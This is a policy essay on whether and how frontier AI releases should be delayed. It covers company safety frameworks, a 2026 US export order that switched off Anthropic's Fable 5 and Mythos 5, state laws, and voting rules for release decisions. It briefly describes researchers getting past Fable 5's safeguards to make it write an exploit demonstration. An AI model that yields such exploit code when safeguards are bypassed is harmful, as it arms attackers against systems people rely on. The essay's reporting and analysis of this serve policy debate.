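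David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suits it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). A large company can afford the testing and paperwork that regulation requires, which might put a small competitor out of business. In June, Sacks also complained that Anthropic had taken a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards too lightly. Both complaints could be true, since a company could exaggerate the dangers of AI in general and play down a fault in its own product.

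What a developer gives up helps show whether its restraint is sincere or self-serving. Anthropic gave up public sales of Mythos Preview, offered its partners up to $100 million in credits, and then released Fable 5 with a filter that annoyed paying customers. Anthropic says that keeping customers' data for 30 days also has real drawbacks. But withholding Mythos Preview brought Anthropic a great deal of publicity in the months before it filed to sell shares, and nobody outside the company can say whether the decision lost or gained it money overall.

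The way a hold ends is better evidence of the developer's motive. A developer worried about attackers should say beforehand what would end the hold, and end it once attackers have a substitute, while one that mainly values exclusivity has reason to continue. Anthropic gave no timetable in April, which counts against it. But it offered the public a filtered version after nine weeks, well before anyone could download an equivalent, so exclusivity was probably not its main aim. However, OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 by then, which also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to hurry.

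Outside testers can check whether a model is dangerous without knowing why the company said it was. British government testers confirmed much of what Anthropic had claimed about Mythos Preview. If a rule requires every developer to submit to such tests, regulators do not have to guess whether a developer is sincere.

### What the companies' own frameworks settle

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a policy on dangerous capabilities, and each leaves the final decision to the company.

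Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated "High" or "Critical" needs adequate safeguards before release. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who decide. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

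The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", including one for help with severe cyberattacks. When a model reaches such a level, the company prepares a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. A governance body inside Google has to accept the safety case before release.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause alone, reasoning that a pause by one careful developer achieves little while others continue. It now relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

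These policies mostly determine whether a company may deploy a model, with little on when or to whom. OpenAI gives both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber a Critical rating but sells only Astra to the public. The ratings don't specify how many weeks to give defenders, or whether to include a mobile-money operator among them. The policies also focus on the harm a release might do, so they give little guidance on premise 6, which requires comparing that harm with what people lose by waiting.

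OpenAI's clause about rivals comes closest to premise 4, because withholding a model achieves less once attackers can get an equivalent. But under the clause, one company's mistake can also become a reason for another to lower its standards.

### The June 2026 export order

The US government had meanwhile been working on its own process. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then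 choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and work with officials to select those partners. The order expressly avoided creating a mandatory licence for releasing models.

Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, on June 9. The next day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block models if the tests showed unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism.

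At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell a single company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. Anthropic now needed a licence before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Both were off by midnight, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*.

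The letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that the bypass gave users something like a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and that the government had presented only verbal evidence. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to write one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic tried the same task on eight other models, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and all eight produced the demonstration.

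Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that every developer's safeguards have such gaps, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The order may also have had a second motive. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

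The government eased the order in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

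Anthropic published its commitments. It added a classifier that blocks the reported technique, and promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards so that they could test both before broad release. It also promised to notify the government of serious jailbreaks, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, join the federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, and supply staff and computing power for joint research. Public access to Fable 5 began to return on July 1.

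### The order as a model of government decision

The order's main strength was its speed. The models were shut off within seven hours of the letter's arrival. If the bypass had been as serious as Sacks said, months of public consultation would have given attackers time to use it. Shutting off a hosted model is also reversible, and access returned within three weeks.

Users had no notice, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most had no contractual remedy either, since the provider was obeying the law. An emergency can justify the lack of warning, but it does not explain why officials left their reasons out of a letter meant only for Anthropic. Without those reasons, the company could not know exactly what it had to fix.

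The legal basis was weak. Commerce cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also cited a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to foreign nationals of every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A foreign user sends a question and gets an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside export control. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to such use, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the government lacked this power.

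Commerce could have argued that access might amount to handing over the technology, because a foreign laboratory can use a model's answers to train a copy. It could also have argued that some answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled information. The *Harvard Law Review* essay finds both arguments strained. Export rules for foreigners inside the country exempt the compiled form of ordinary software, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the original code from it. Lutnick's letter also restricted the models themselves, without identifying any dangerous answers. Rozenshtein had called the authority plausible on June 15, but Bloomberg did not publish the letter until the next day. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

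The public evidence did not support a recall on this scale, though officials may have had intelligence they could not share. By Anthropic's account, the government's testers later praised even the old safeguards. The restriction was also poorly matched to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, American criminals would have kept their access, while some of the employees best able to repair the safeguards would have lost theirs.

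Secrecy also made it hard to rule out a political motive. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contracts, and the Pentagon later declared the company a supply chain risk. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. None of this proves retaliation, but if the government had published a standard beforehand, anyone could have checked whether Fable 5 and rival models met it.

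At first, the order treated allies and adversaries alike. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Treating allies this way harms foreign defenders and also weakens future attempts at withholding. CEPA, a think tank that studies US-European relations, argues that customers in Europe and Asia are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and that Chinese open-weight models are an obvious choice because no country can suddenly ban their use. As those models win customers, their makers have more reason to build the next substitute for a withheld model.

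A better law might keep the speed by letting officials suspend a hosted model immediately, but make the suspension lapse after, say, 14 days unless they showed their evidence to a judge or an independent panel. Anthropic itself accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Which current rules can delay a release

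Most of the rules now in place or proposed in the United States and Britain leave the release date to the developer. OpenAI slowed Astra in August, and Anthropic paused its general releases in November, without any public order to do so. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* therefore goes too far in concluding from the June order that the government rather than the companies will now decide which models are too dangerous.

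| Arrangement | What it involves | Can officials use it to delay a release? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | Voluntary tests before release | No |
| White House framework, August 2026 | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before other partners | Only if the developer agrees |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditors, a board committee | No |
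| California's SB 53, in force | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| UK's proposed Manchester Compact | International principles on oversight, disclosure and independent checks | No |
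| US export controls | A licence before foreigners may use a model | Yes in practice, on uncertain legal grounds |

The White House framework deals most directly with releases, but outsiders know little about it. The executive order made the test and the threshold for covered models classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order did not classify the voluntary framework, but officials chose not to publish that either. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump on September 9 to release it. The next day CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished. CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* confirms that the framework gives the government no authority to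 delay or prevent a release.

The framework can still affect who gets a model and when. A developer that uses the full 30 days gives the government access a month before its other partners. If those partners could otherwise have started at once, they lose a month of their head start. The NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, also has a conflict of interest. It protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, so it may prefer that some flaws stay unpatched. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that critics fear Washington is quietly deciding which companies get ahead. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models, "where it can be seen and questioned".

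Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework therefore gives an American developer planning to publish a model's weights no reason to let officials examine the model first, even though nobody can reverse the release. Officials may have left out open models because they believe that the strongest models are closed and that they cannot make a Chinese developer take part.

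Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the September accord, which Trump called "morally binding". At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to adopt minimum internal standards by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant partly to stop models from getting into systems in unexpected ways, so they address incidents like the Hugging Face break-in more than the question of who should get a model. An auditor could still help with that question by checking whether a company had met its own conditions for release.

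State laws may do more than the table shows. California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer's framework said it would not release a model until outside testers had failed to break its filter, the developer could face a penalty for releasing the model early. But the law does not require such a condition, and it gives companies some reason to keep their promises vague. The ban on false statements is also relevant to the marketing charge, at least for claims about catastrophic risk.

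New York's law will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Such fines are very small for companies of this size. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require yearly independent audits.

Britain has the expertise to assess an AI system before release, but no law requires the developer to wait for the result. Its AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before launch with Anthropic's permission. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, which Britain will promote during its G20 presidency in 2027. He indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

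### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning developers can produce a bad result if each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a group whose members all want what is best but may misjudge the consequences of a step that affects everyone. Any member can take the step alone, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth.

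Suppose five developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if released, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is safe. The chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten developers it would be about 65%, even though each developer's chance of error is the same.

Open weights fit this description best. When one developer publishes a model's weights, everyone gets the capability, and the other four developers' restraint no longer protects against attackers who can download the model. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 undercut Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos-class models in this way, whether or not the release was a mistake. The curse is milder for hosted models because a developer that releases one by mistake can add filters or switch it off.

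Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which members give some weight to the group's judgment instead of acting on their own. They can pool their evidence before anyone acts. A member who cannot talk to the others can treat their restraint as a sign that acting may be a mistake. The group can also agree to follow a vote or an institution's decision.

A veto creates the opposite risk, that a beneficial release will be blocked. Suppose a release would do more good than harm, and each judge has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous. If a single regulator holds a veto over all developers, its mistake keeps the model from everyone, however many others see that it is safe. If five bodies each hold a veto, for example in five countries where a developer wants to launch at the same time, the chance that at least one wrongly blocks the release is 41%. The table compares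 the rules, assuming five independent judges who err 10% of the time in either direction, or one regulator with the same error rate.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful model comes out | Chance that everyone wrongly loses a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five may release | 41% | 0.001% |
| Majority of five decides | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| One regulator decides | 10% | 10% |
| Any one of five may veto | 0.001% | 41% |

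Majority rule is the only rule that keeps both chances low, but it does so only if the judges make their mistakes independently. Developers read the same benchmarks, hire from the same small group of people and face the same commercial pressure. If all five judges always made the same mistakes, every row would show 10% in both columns. Developers might also vote to hold back a rival's product. Independent testers with different methods would make better voters.

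A veto is less dangerous if it expires. If a regulator wrongly blocks a model for 30 days, the public gets its benefits a month late, whereas an unlimited veto could delay them for years. Officials could renew the hold, but only by presenting new evidence and saying which preparation was still unfinished. The expiry date would also put pressure on defenders, who would know when their head start was due to end.

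An American veto would not bind Z.ai or any other foreign developer. But the strongest closed models are American, and Epoch AI estimates that they lead open ones in hacking by six to seven months. A shared rule among a handful of American companies could therefore keep a new capability from most attackers for about that long. After that, the rule would work only if Chinese developers had agreed to it too.
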